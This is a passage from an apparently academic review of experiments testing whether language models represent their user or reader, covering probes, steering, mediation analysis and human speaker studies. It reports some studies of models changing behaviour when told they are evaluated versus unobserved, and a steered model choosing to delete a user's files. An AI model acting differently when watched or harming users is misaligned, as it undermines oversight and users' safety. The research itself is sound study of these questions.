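The researchers also trained probes on the activations of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The probes identified the type of wording 98.8% of the time and the gender of the name 71.7% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The first figure isn't surprising, because the two kinds of prompt contain different words. For Z, it matters whether both cues lead to the same state, and the paper contradicts itself on this. The abstract describes names and wording as sharing a representational space, while the detailed analysis describes them as largely separate. Both were easiest to detect at the fifth layer, but that doesn't show that they lead to the same state, because one layer can contain many unrelated directions.

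### Telling a model who is watching

Researchers can describe the reader to a model outright instead of leaving it to infer the reader from cues. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether artificial intelligence is conscious. They ran 100 ten-round debates and gave the models one of five descriptions of who was watching. They mainly measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and how much it changed between the first round and the last.

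| What the models were told | Change in diversity | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are evaluating you | +24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| You are being evaluated (no university named) | +24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An automated AI system is evaluating you | +22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is observing you | +20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | +17.7% | 1,239 characters |

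The actual readers were the same in every debate. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo collected and analyzed all the debates, including those in which they told the models that nobody was observing. Only the input text changed, so any effect came from X.

The five groups differed overall in diversity (F(4, 94) = 2.79, p = 0.031). After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between debates evaluated by university researchers and debates with researchers as a passive audience. The difference between evaluated and unobserved debates, which the paper's title is about, was not significant. The groups differed much more clearly in message length (F(4, 95) = 19.55, p < 0.001), but messages for the passive audience were only about 3% longer than those in every other group.

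Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that a second run of four of the conditions gave almost identical averages, with three of the four matching to a tenth of a percentage point. Individual debates varied so much that two independent sets of 20 should typically differ by one or two points, so the independence of the runs is worth checking. The paper also describes the condition with the automated system inconsistently, in one passage as monitoring by an AI and in another as a reworded version of an unobserved setting, which makes its middling result hard to interpret.

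The averages don't fit a single state for "someone is reading this", which should change message length and diversity in a fixed ratio. Compared with the unobserved debates, those under evaluation by researchers had a larger rise in diversity and hardly any extra length, while those with a passive audience had longer messages and a smaller rise in diversity. The model could have had two states, one for an audience and one for evaluation. It could equally have had separate links from words such as "evaluated" and "audience" to different features of style.

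Covas and Hidalgo Toledo point out that diversity rose less when the same monitoring vocabulary was negated, as in "absolutely NOT being observed". They take this as evidence that the model responded to the meaning of the sentence and not just to its keywords. However, this difference is one of those that were no longer significant after the correction. If it were reliable, their conclusion would be reasonable, but understanding a negated sentence about observers still wouldn't require a lasting state that stands for an observer.

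They also suggest that training on human ratings may have linked talk of human evaluation to a more formal style, or that the text the models learned from already contained that link. They tested neither explanation. One way to distinguish the two would be to run the same debates on a model before and after it is trained on ratings.

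## Tests that separate a represented reader from a grammatical addressee

A model might change the style of its answer because it has an internal state that represents the reader, or because it links words in the prompt directly to a style. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need prompts for which they predict different answers.

On the grammar-only account, a model has a rule for who "you" refers to and many learned links from particular words to particular styles, but no state that represents the reader. On the reader-representation account, it has such a state, called Z in the previous section.

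| Test | Grammar-only account predicts | Reader-representation account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reader and keep every "you" | Whatever depends on "you" stays the same, and the answer changes only where the new words have learned links to it | The state changes, and several features of the answer change with it |
| Keep the reader and remove all second-person forms | The supposed state weakens or disappears | The state survives, and the answer still suits the reader |
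| Have the user request a letter whose "you" is someone else | The text suits whoever "you" refers to, and the user drops out | The letter suits its recipient, and a note after it still suits the user |
| Give a new cue and measure an unrelated behavior | No effect, unless training linked the two | The same effect as a familiar cue to the same attribute |
| Make the reader's knowledge differ from the facts | The answer depends on what the text says, no matter who knows it | The answer depends on what this reader knows |
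| Give the same attribute to the user or to a third person | The same effect either way, or a difference due to the pronoun | The answer is written to suit the attribute mainly when the user has it |
| Intervene on the supposed state | No change, or the pronouns and facts change too | The fit to the reader changes, while grammar and facts stay intact |

None of these tests is decisive alone, because a model could plausibly pass any one of them without representing its reader.

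### Changing the reader and the pronoun together

Researchers can vary the reader and the pronoun in one experiment. Suppose a user writes either "I'm 48. Why does the moon change shape?" or the same message with "8". The researchers write the first sentence of the reply themselves, as "You may have noticed that the moon changes shape" or "The moon changes shape every month". They then let the model continue, with or without second-person forms to match, and count the words per sentence. Here are three possible results, all with invented numbers:

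| Invented result | Age 48, no "you" | Age 48, "you" | Age 8, no "you" | Age 8, "you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 20 | 10 |

The main effect of the reader is the difference between the two ages, averaged over both pronoun conditions. In result A it is ½[(20 − 12) + (18 − 10)] = 8 words. The main effect of the pronoun is ½[(20 − 18) + (12 − 10)] = 2 words. The interaction is the age effect with "you" minus the age effect without it, which is (18 − 10) − (20 − 12) = 0, so the user's age has the same effect whether or not the reply contains "you".

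In result B, the reader effect is 0 and the pronoun effect is 6, as we'd expect if "you" simply went with a chattier style. In result C, age makes no difference without "you" and a difference of 8 words with it. The reader effect of 4 is an average that describes neither condition, so the interaction of 8 is more informative. It could mean that the model uses its information about the reader only when addressing someone directly, or that it has learned to write like a children's book when "I'm 8" and "you" occur together.

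Result A fits a reader representation best, but a direct link from "I'm 8" to short sentences would also produce it. This is the most likely false positive whenever researchers change the reader, because they have to change some words to do so. Removing "you" has a different weakness. Role markers and commands such as "Hold the ball up to the lamp" still show that someone is being addressed, so an internal state that survives the removal may represent only "the other participant".

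With equal numbers of replies in each cell, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many replies. An interaction can also appear on one scale and not another. In result A, age reduces sentence length by 8 words in both conditions, but this is a 40% reduction without "you" and a 44% reduction with it.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) uses an interaction to separate self from other. The researchers trained models on the same sentences, presented either as the model's own replies or as the thoughts of someone called Sam. They took the difference between the shift in the models' judgments about themselves and the shift in their judgments about Sam, then compared that difference between the two kinds of training. A shift common to all judgments would cancel out.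 Judgments about Jordan, who did not appear in the training sentences, gave similar results to those about Sam, so the models may have learned something about other people in general. A test of whether a model represents one particular user therefore also needs a second person, to show whether the effect is specific to that user.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied who would see a model's answer. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 factual questions along with a user's wrong belief about the answer. They told the models to assume either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that only factual correctness counted. The user's mistake shifted answers toward the wrong option by similar amounts in both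 conditions.

This doesn't show that the models lacked a representation of their audience, because the researchers checked separately that the models understood the audience instruction and used it when it mattered. A multiple-choice answer also leaves little to adapt, so a test for such a representation should include behaviors that ought to depend on the audience.

### Someone else's "you" and someone else's attribute

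Suppose the teacher asks for a letter to Mr. Novak, a pupil's father, about a moon project, followed by a note on what she should bring to their meeting. If the model represents her separately from him, it should explain school terms in the letter but not in the note.

The most likely false positive comes from the layout. "Dear Mr. Novak" may prompt the model to write in the style of letters to parents, and the end of the letter may prompt it to return to its usual chatbot style. Researchers can check for this by reversing the roles, so that a father asks for a letter to a teacher and then a note for himself. The layout stays the same, but a model that represents its reader should now explain the school terms in the note rather than the letter.

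A failure is also hard to interpret, since a model might have detailed information about both people and still mix up the pronouns. Oğuz and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 interpreted "I" inside quotation marks correctly no more than 78% of the time, and only 17% when the story favored the wrong reading. Researchers should therefore check that a model can identify who "you" refers to in a letter before they draw conclusions about whether it represents its reader.

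Giving the same attribute to different people avoids some of these problems. The teacher could write "I'm color-blind" or "My sister is color-blind" and then ask for a chart of the moon's phases to use herself. A model that responds only to the word "color-blind" should choose the same colors in both cases. If it represents its reader, it should adapt the colors mainly when the teacher is color-blind.

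An effect of the pronoun can be mistaken for evidence that a model represents its reader. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions with a wrong opinion attached, either in the first person, as in "I am a professor of computer science, and I believe...", or in the third, with "they believe". The models agreed with the first-person opinion more often, by 13.6% on average. But agreement hardly depended on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, differing by at most 4.4% in any one model.

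In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations at the last layer also grouped by pronoun and not by expertise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't encode expertise. However, they compared the activations only along the directions in which the prompts differed most, which can hide smaller differences. A probe trained to predict expertise might still have detected it.

*BASIL* (2025) also found that a user's stated belief shifted models' stated beliefs more than a third party's did. Shapira and colleagues found the same for unsupported claims, although a claim from an apparently reliable source had a much larger effect than one from the user. These comparisons control for the content of the claim, but the user is still "I" and the other person is still "they" or a name.

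Two prompts could test whether models agree more with a user's "I believe" statements because of the pronoun or because the opinion is the user's. In *My colleague wrote, "I believe the answer is B,"* the opinion is in the first person but belongs to someone else. In *The person typing this message believes the answer is B*, the opinion is the user's but is in the third person. Models should agree more with the colleague if the pronoun causes the extra agreement, and more with the person typing if the cause is that the opinion is the user's.

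### New cues and mistaken readers

A shared state should connect cues and behaviors that have little else in common. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a similar idea about people, in which one model of a conversational partner guides both understanding and speaking. Listeners take "bonnet" to mean an engine cover when the speaker has a British accent and a hat when the accent is American. Speakers describing postcards of New York used bare place names when they thought the listener was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions when they didn't.

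Researchers could have a chatbot's user write "colour", then check whether the model reads "bonnet" as part of a car and suggests a "torch" for a demonstration about the moon. This tests whether a spelling affects both how the model understands one word and whether it chooses another. But British texts tend to contain all three words, so a false positive would most likely come from an association already in the training text. An attribute invented for the experiment would help avoid this. For example, the prompt could state that members of a fictional club can't look at bright lights. The model could then learn that a user is a member from a badge, a greeting or a meeting place, and each cue should lead it to suggest a moon demonstration without a lamp.

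Testing whether a model represents what its reader knows has a further difficulty, because a user can't state a fact she doesn't know, so the model has to get it from another source. The teacher might attach a new school timetable she hasn't read and ask for a reminder to the class about Friday's assembly, which the new timetable has moved to Thursday. A model that represents what she knows should tell her about the change.

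The most likely false positive here is a model that passes by pointing out any disagreement between two texts. Researchers need another version in which the teacher has read the timetable and asks for a reminder about the assembly "on its old day", for a list of past events. Both prompts mention the same two days, but only the first teacher needs to be told about the change.

Agreement with a mistaken user is poor evidence of this kind of representation. If the teacher says that the Earth's shadow causes the moon's phases and the model agrees, it may have adopted the claim as it would adopt one from a reference book. Shapira and colleagues interpret much of this agreement that way. A better test is to ask the model to predict what the teacher will tell her class and, separately, to say what causes the phases. If it predicts that she will say the Earth's shadow but gives the correct cause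 itself, it has kept her belief apart from the facts. Even then, it could have copied "the Earth's shadow" from her message, so the prompt should also mention a colleague with a different belief.

### How psychologists separated the speaker from the listener

Galati and Brennan's experiment with human speakers is the closest model for these designs. Each speaker told a cartoon story to one listener, then retold it to that listener and to a new one. Comparing the first telling with the retelling to the new listener isolates the effect of the speaker's practice, because both listeners are hearing the story for the first time. Comparing the two retellings isolates the effect of the listener's knowledge. Half the speakers retold the story to the original listener first and half to the new listener first, which kept fatigue from favoring either retelling.

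The differences below come with 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| Measure | Effect of having told the story before | Effect of the listener having heard it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 85 story events mentioned | 0.71 ± 1.91 points | 2.48 ± 1.28 points |
| Words per event | 0.11 ± 0.67 | 0.87 ± 0.53 |
| Clarity of identical phrases, rated 1 to 5 | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.07 |
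| Duration per syllable | 11.9 ± 21.8 ms | 1.3 ± 24.9 ms |

Practice had no clear effect on the first three measures. The listener's effect on clarity was reliable across raters but only marginal across phrases. The intervals for duration are too wide for strong conclusions.

An earlier study by Bard and colleagues compared first mentions of words only with repetitions to a new listener. They found the repetitions less clear and concluded that pronunciation ignores the listener. Galati and Brennan pointed out that without a repetition to the original listener, nobody could tell whether the words would have been even less clear for someone who had already heard them.

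Galati and Brennan tested three of the four combinations of whether the speaker has told the story before and whether the listener has heard it. They left out a speaker telling the story for the first time to someone who has heard it from somebody else. They acknowledge that, without this case, they can't separate the effect of what the listener knows from the effect of what speaker and listener know they share. A speaker might also shorten the story because seeing the same listener reminds them of the earlier telling, without working out what the listener knows.

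To copy this design with a chatbot, researchers have to include the earlier explanation in the input, since a new conversation normally contains no record of it. They could put the same explanation of the moon's phases in two prompts, one saying that the model gave it to this user and the other saying that the model gave it to her colleague. In both prompts, the user then asks for an explanation of the phases. A model that represents what she has heard should give a shorter explanation if the earlier one was for her. The most likely false positive is a model that has merely learned to summarize when told "you explained this to me".

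A model might also change its style for everybody. *Compensating for an Inattentive Audience* describes speakers who learned the names of cartoon monsters with two partners, one of whom was sometimes inattentive. When that partner was inattentive during an irrelevant task beforehand, speakers became more descriptive with both partners. When the partner was inattentive during the name learning, speakers were more descriptive with that partner than with the other. A study with only one partner could have mistaken the general change for an adjustment to that person.

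### Controlling for the pronoun inside the model

Researchers looking for these differences in activations need to know how much the pronoun contributes by itself. Any test that uses a probe also needs a wording baseline, which Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls a floor. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* includes a pronoun control for its pain direction. The study measured how far along that direction each sentence lay, using first- and third-person versions of pain sentences and of control sentences about other feelings and sensations.

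The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen first-person sentence lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen third-person one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across three models, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.86 for pain sentences and 0.58 to 0.63 for control sentences. The pronoun alone thus separates the sentences slightly, and much of the separation appears only when they are about pain.

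In Llama-3.1-8B, first-person pain sentences lay 6.0 units beyond their controls and third-person ones lay 2.9 units beyond theirs, an interaction between pronoun and content of 3.1 units. The first-person gap was also about twice the third-person gap in the other two models. This could be a false positive, because the direction came from first-person sentences and may fit them better for that reason. Repeating the measurement with a direction built from third-person sentences would help settle this.

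The result can also reverse depending on which layer is examined. The study quoted the same 20 insults and threats as aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user, and compared each with neutral requests in the same framing. At the late layer where the researchers had built the pain direction, harm aimed at the assistant registered less than harm aimed at either of the others. It registered more in some early and middle layers, most clearly in Qwen2.5-32B, where it did so in 15 of the 64 layers.

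The pronoun control compares first with third person, so a test of the reader still needs a second-person version. It could use something that either participant can do, such as making a mistake:

| | The user made the mistake | The model made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | User writes "I made a mistake" | Model writes "I made a mistake" |
| "You" | Model writes "You made a mistake" | User writes "You made a mistake" |

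A direction that encodes the pronoun would separate the rows, and one that encodes the participant would separate the columns. The user's turns lie on one diagonal and the model's on the other, so a direction that only encodes whose turn it is would appear as an interaction between pronoun and participant. Tone could also be mistaken for the participant, because "You made a mistake" sounds like an accusation and "I made a mistake" sounds like an apology. To prevent this, the researchers would need neutral sentences such as "You opened the file" in all four cells.

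### Checking what else an intervention changes

Suppose steering a model toward "child" makes its explanation of the moon simpler. Researchers should check that "you" still refers to the user, that the explanation still says the moon shines by reflected sunlight, and that a letter to Mr. Novak, an adult, still suits him. If the letter becomes childish too, the steering has probably changed the model's general style.

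Even these checks can miss a side effect. In open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported agreement with users' false beliefs. The models agreed less and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, which suggests that the weights were not specific to the user. When an intervention gives a false positive, the most likely cause is a general mechanism of this kind, so researchers should also test how the model treats information from and about other people.

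Researchers also need to compare the intervention with steering of the same strength in other directions. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Qwen2.5-7B could press either a button described as relieving its pain but deleting the user's files, or one connected to nothing. It chose to delete the files in 3.5% of trials without steering and 48.0% with the pain direction. A random direction of the same length raised the rate to 35.6%, so most of the increase can't be attributed to pain specifically. In a different version, where the harmful button promised no relief and the alternative turned on a desk lamp, the pain direction had a clearly larger effect than the random one. A test for a reader representation should likewise compare the "child" direction with random directions and directions for simple style. The "child" direction should change behaviors that depend on the user being a child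 more than either of the others does.

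## Reading user attributes from a model's activations

Researchers need a direction in a model's activations associated with children before they can steer the model toward "child". Chen and colleagues looked for such directions in Llama-2-Chat-13B in 2024, and their study started a line of work on inferring user attributes from a chatbot's activations.

### Two probes and a dashboard

The researchers needed conversations labeled with facts about the user and found no suitable collection of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of about 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns each. The prompts gave the imaginary user an attribute and told the model to reflect it in the conversation. The attributes were age (four groups), gender (two), education (three) and socioeconomic status (three). To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 guess the attribute from the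 finished conversation. Its guesses matched the label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it usually couldn't determine education unless the user had mentioned it.

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. The reading probe used activations at the last token of an unfinished reply that they added to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is". The control probe used activations at the end of the user's last message, just before an ordinary reply. On conversations not used in training, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time and the control probes 91% to 96%. The unfinished reply prompts the model to guess the attribute, so a reading probe, unlike a control probe, may pick up a guess that the model wouldn't have made otherwise.

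Accuracy generally rose from lower to higher layers, as it would even if the layers only added a record of the user's words. The unfinished sentence ends with the same word in every conversation, so its last token enters the first layer as the same list of numbers every time. Accuracy therefore has to start at chance and rise as the layers mix in earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues took the rise as a sign that the reading probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, but it doesn't rule that out.

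The steering results are harder to explain away. For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model toward two contrasting users, and GPT-4 had to match the answers to the users. Guessing would be right about half the time. With directions from the control probes, GPT-4 was right for 100% of the questions on age and education, 97% on socioeconomic status and 93% on gender. With directions from the reading probes, it was right for 80% to 93%, depending on the attribute. The control probes therefore gave better steering directions, even though they predicted the attributes slightly less accurately. In one case, the model had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after steering toward low socioeconomic status it claimed that there were no direct flights.

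The researchers built these probes into a chat window with a dashboard, called TalkTuner, which showed the model's apparent picture of the user and let the user change it. Nineteen people used it to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise program. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college, female" would have done better, scoring at least 82%, because all 19 participants had a degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

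The dashboard's mistakes may be more revealing. One man who hadn't explicitly stated his gender was getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the person but matched the model's behavior. We would expect this pattern if the model had an internal state that represented the user and that state was wrong, but a handful of incidents in a small study can't establish that the state caused the suggestions.

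### How much the words give away

The models that wrote the probe's training conversations were instructed to let the user's attribute show. For example, an imaginary user might mention her homework and her bedtime, which makes it obvious that she is a child. A probe trained on such conversations could succeed by detecting a record of those words in the activations, even if no state represents the user's age.

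Garg measured how far the words alone would go. The method places a probe's score between two reference points. Let T be the property to predict, I everything the model received, and O a restricted description of it. The floor is the best possible prediction of T from O. For a numerical property such as a distance,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T).

Var(T) is how much T varies overall, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much it still varies, on average, among cases with the same O. The floor is 1 if O determines T completely and 0 if O doesn't help. The ceiling has the same formula with I in place of O, and the headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

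U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. In the reanalysis of Chen and colleagues' conversations, O consists of weighted counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The floor is what a simple classifier can learn from these counts without a language model. It isn't really a limit on information, because the counts contain much of the original text. Garg can't estimate the ceiling for these conversations and sets it to 1.

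| Attribute | Most common group | Words alone (floor) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe lies within the 95% confidence interval of its floor, and every control probe falls below its floor. For gender, the reading probe gives

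U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25,

or 0.27 with Garg's unrounded figures. It would be a mistake to conclude that the activations supply a quarter of what the words leave out. The confidence interval for the gender floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and over that range U runs from 0.45 down to 0. With a floor of 0.92, each extra point of probe accuracy adds 0.125 to U, compared with 0.02 if the floor were 0.50. Chen and colleagues tested their gender probes on 480 conversations, so the two-point difference amounts to about ten of them. Small shortfalls look just as dramatic. The control probe for education is four points below the floor, which gives a U of −1.17. Garg therefore relies on the raw scores here.

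The activations may contain the information even when a probe scores below the floor. The word classifier uses the whole conversation, while a control probe uses only the activations at one token, which the model uses to prepare a reply. The control probes also gave the better steering directions, so accuracy is a poor guide to which direction affects the answers.

Garg also examined where the cues come from. A classifier that used only the user's turns did about as well as one that used the whole conversation (0.91 to 0.98), so the imaginary users' own messages were enough to reveal their attributes. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 0.90 for socioeconomic status, 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender. (The released data don't allow this test for education.) Garg concludes that part of the cue was the style of the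 model that wrote the conversations. This explanation is weaker for gender, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 0.77. Llama-2-Chat may have written users whose gender was less obvious.

The lower floors allow a more informative test. If a gender probe trained on GPT-3.5's conversations reached 0.94 on Llama-2-Chat's, U would be (0.94 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.75. Garg reports no probe scores for this case but found a similar pattern in research on truth. A word classifier trained on true and false statements about which number is larger or smaller scored at chance (0.49) on statements about Spanish translations. Published probes trained on the same number statements reached 0.97 on the translation statements, which gives a U of 0.94.

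Chen and colleagues also tested their gender probes on text by real people. They put five comments by each of 3,044 Reddit users into the user's message. Averaged over the two genders, accuracy was 0.85 for the reading probe and 0.70 for the control probe. There is no wording baseline for the comments, so it's unclear how much of this accuracy is due to phrases such as "my wife".

Garg concludes only that the published accuracies can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. When the words make the attribute obvious, a word classifier will do well whether or not the model represents the user. The word classifier's accuracy also has no bearing on the steering results, which depend on how the answers change when the activations change.

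### From statements to hints

One way around the problem is to train a probe on one kind of cue and test it on another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, did this with four open models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B. They trained probes for gender, race and class on 2,500 prompts in which the user stated all three. Each prompt also mentioned someone else with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". Another 500 prompts contained no such information.

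On prompts of the same kind, the probes' AUC was above 0.98 for the three larger models and above 0.92 for OLMo2. Since these prompts state the answer, the scores are open to the same objection as those of Chen and colleagues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also applied the same probes to prompts that only hint at it.

Probes on Magistral predicted gender from sentences like "My name's Connor" with an AUC of 0.989 and race from last names with an AUC of 0.984, judged against US census records. In the three larger models, the probes' gender scores for 50 occupations had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of US workers in each occupation who are women. Class scores correlated less strongly with hourly wages, at 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen3.

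The researchers also used 59 names, jobs and cultural items, such as skateboards and opera, that 398 Americans had rated in an earlier survey. The GPT-OSS probes ordered pairs of items as the survey did 80.3% of the time on gender and race and 68.3% of the time on class. Guessing would get 50%, and the probes did barely better than that when ordering clothing by class, at 51.2%.

The probes could still recover an attribute from the first message more than five turns later, with little loss of accuracy. By contrast, three participants in Chen and colleagues' study noticed that the dashboard changed often and stopped reflecting what they had said at the start. This may be because the models differed, or because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's users had stated their attributes outright.

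In a steering test, the models guessed whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user's name was Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. Stronger steering shifted the guesses further toward the expected answers. This shows that the steering directions affect what a model guesses when someone asks it about the user, but the model may not use them to produce ordinary answers.

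### Does this escape the wording objection?

Garg's version of the objection doesn't apply to this probe. A word classifier trained on "I'm a man" and "I'm a woman" can't learn that Connor is usually a man's name, so it should do little better than chance on the hints. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't report this baseline, but it's hard to see how it could come near the probe's 0.989. The probe must be using something that Magistral learned about names in training.

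However, Magistral may have learned something about the word "Connor" and not about the user. Before chatbots, researchers represented each word by a fixed list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. The survey of 59 items comes from a study that found gender, race and class in such lists. A direction in a chat model's activations could similarly indicate that a text contains words associated with men, without representing anyone as a man. A classifier trained on these fixed lists, using the same statements and tested on the same hints, would be a stricter baseline. If it matched the probes, the results would mainly show that the models have learned which words go together. The gender that the probe predicted for each occupation correlated at 0.795 with the share of women among people mentioned in that occupation in a sample of OLMo2's training text, which fits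 either interpretation.

The probes remained accurate on prompts that also mentioned other people, such as "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy", so they weren't responding to every mention of money. But all the hints were about the user, as in "I work as a nanny". Without comparisons such as "I'm looking for a nanny" or "My neighbor's name is Connor", we can't tell whether a hint changes the model's representation of the user or just adds a gendered word to the conversation.

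It is also uncertain how well probes trained on statements work in real conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* with 13 attributes, including gender, education, and the user's intent and trust in AI. They trained one set of probes on requests that began with a cue to an attribute, and another on conversations from two existing collections. They labeled each conversation with the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user. The scores below are averages over the possible values of each attribute, so rare values count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

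| Trained on → tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cues → added cues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Added cues → conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Conversations → conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Conversations → added cues | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Holmov and colleagues conclude that added cues can produce representations that differ substantially from those in natural conversation. But part of the drop could instead come from a difference in what the labels mean. In the prompts with added cues, the label is the attribute in the cue, while in the conversations it is the model's own assessment of the user. More than half of the conversations were also prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, which are not typical chats.

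These results therefore don't contradict Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, whose probes covered only three attributes and carried over to short sentences about names, jobs and hobbies. But they show that near-perfect accuracy on added cues doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. The conversation probes would also need a wording baseline. Holmov and colleagues compared theirs with probes trained on random numbers, which doesn't measure how much the words alone would predict.

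### What a perfect probe would leave open

If a gender probe were right every time on real conversations while every wording baseline stayed at chance, the activations would contain information about the user's gender, but the model's answers might not depend on it.

Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the gender of a sign-off name but doesn't use it to write the answer, because a probe could often identify the gender although the names hardly affected the documents. However, they probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the documents apparently came from GPT-4, so the two findings may not apply to the same model. They also used only 20 names, which a word classifier could have memorized, so the probe probably did much worse than such a classifier would have.

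Llama-2-Chat offers a clearer example of information that doesn't reach the output. When Chen and colleagues asked it directly for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. In one conversation they examined layer by layer, the middle layers favored the correct gender and the last two layers overrode it. The model might still have used the information in other answers, such as clothing suggestions.

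Names sometimes affect answers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave GPT-OSS the user's first name as a stored memory and asked it to suggest a sport. It recommended dance, hip-hop and Zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names. Unlike in the sign-off test, the name clearly belonged to the user. But the model could have linked names like Amy directly to Zumba, without representing the user's gender. To test this, researchers have to change the model's representation of gender while keeping the name the same, as later steering experiments try to do.

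Even a perfect probe would not show whether it was detecting the writer's gender or the reader's. In the Reddit test, the commenters weren't taking part in the chat and would never see a reply. The probe was scored on whether it identified the commenter's gender, regardless of the actual reader's. The training conversations can't be used to tell the two roles apart either, because the imaginary user who writes each message would also read the answer.

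The same ambiguity could arise when a teacher pastes in a pupil's misspelled question about the moon and adds, "I'll read your answer myself." A probe should identify a child if its direction represents the author of the question, and an adult if it represents the reader.

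## Changing the user representation and measuring the answer

Suppose a mechanic wants to know whether a car's low-fuel light depends on the fuel gauge. She can push the needle to "empty" while the tank is full. If the light comes on, it depends on the gauge. If it stays off, the light and the gauge probably respond to the tank separately, so the gauge predicts the light without affecting it. Using a probe is like looking at the needle, and steering is like moving it, so an intervention can be stronger evidence than even a very accurate probe.

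Several behaviors that depend on the reader should change together, while facts and grammar stay the same, because a change in one answer isn't enough evidence.

### Two steps from the user to the answer

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate state and the part that bypasses it. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to suggest a lamp for a moon demonstration. Let x₀ be her request, and let x₁ be the same request with "I don't have much money" added. The two texts produce the states z₀ and z₁ in whatever represents the user. Y(x, z) is the average price of the suggested lamps when the text is x and researchers set the state to z. These prices are invented:

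| Invented average price | State z₀ | State z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Text x₀ (money not mentioned) | $40 | $25 |
| Text x₁ (little money) | $35 | $20 |

The total effect of the added sentence is Y(x₁, z₁) − Y(x₀, z₀) = −$20. The indirect effect, which passes through the state, is Y(x₀, z₁) − Y(x₀, z₀) = −$15. The direct effect, which bypasses it, is Y(x₁, z₀) − Y(x₀, z₀) = −$5. Three quarters of the total effect passes through the state. In a real model, the indirect and direct effects may not add up to the total, because the text and the state can interact.

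*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses a causal model of this general kind to describe how language models adapt to users. It also proposes an "indirect intervention" for cases where researchers can't set the intermediate state directly. Researchers can set it directly in an open model because they have access to its activations.

In 2025, Chen, Wu and colleagues followed up their dashboard study with *What Kind of User Are You?*, a mediation analysis of several open models. To study how a user's attributes affect the model's representation of that user, they trained probes on synthetic conversations, then removed single words from a user's message to see how much each removal changed the probe's prediction. The probes also identified the gender of real Reddit users from their comments 89.5% of the time, although they hadn't been trained on such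 comments.

To test whether the user representation affects the answer, they kept the user's request the same and moved the activations along the probe's direction. They repeated this for 120 requests and report that it had the same effect on the answers as stating the attribute in the prompt. As they gradually raised the user's represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the suggested items also changed gradually. The dashboard study had already steered Llama-2-Chat successfully, and the follow-up found that the user representation had a causal role in every model tested.

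Even when both steps succeed, measuring the size of the indirect effect also requires a push as large as the change that a user's own words would cause. A push ten times larger might change an answer in a way that no real user's words would.

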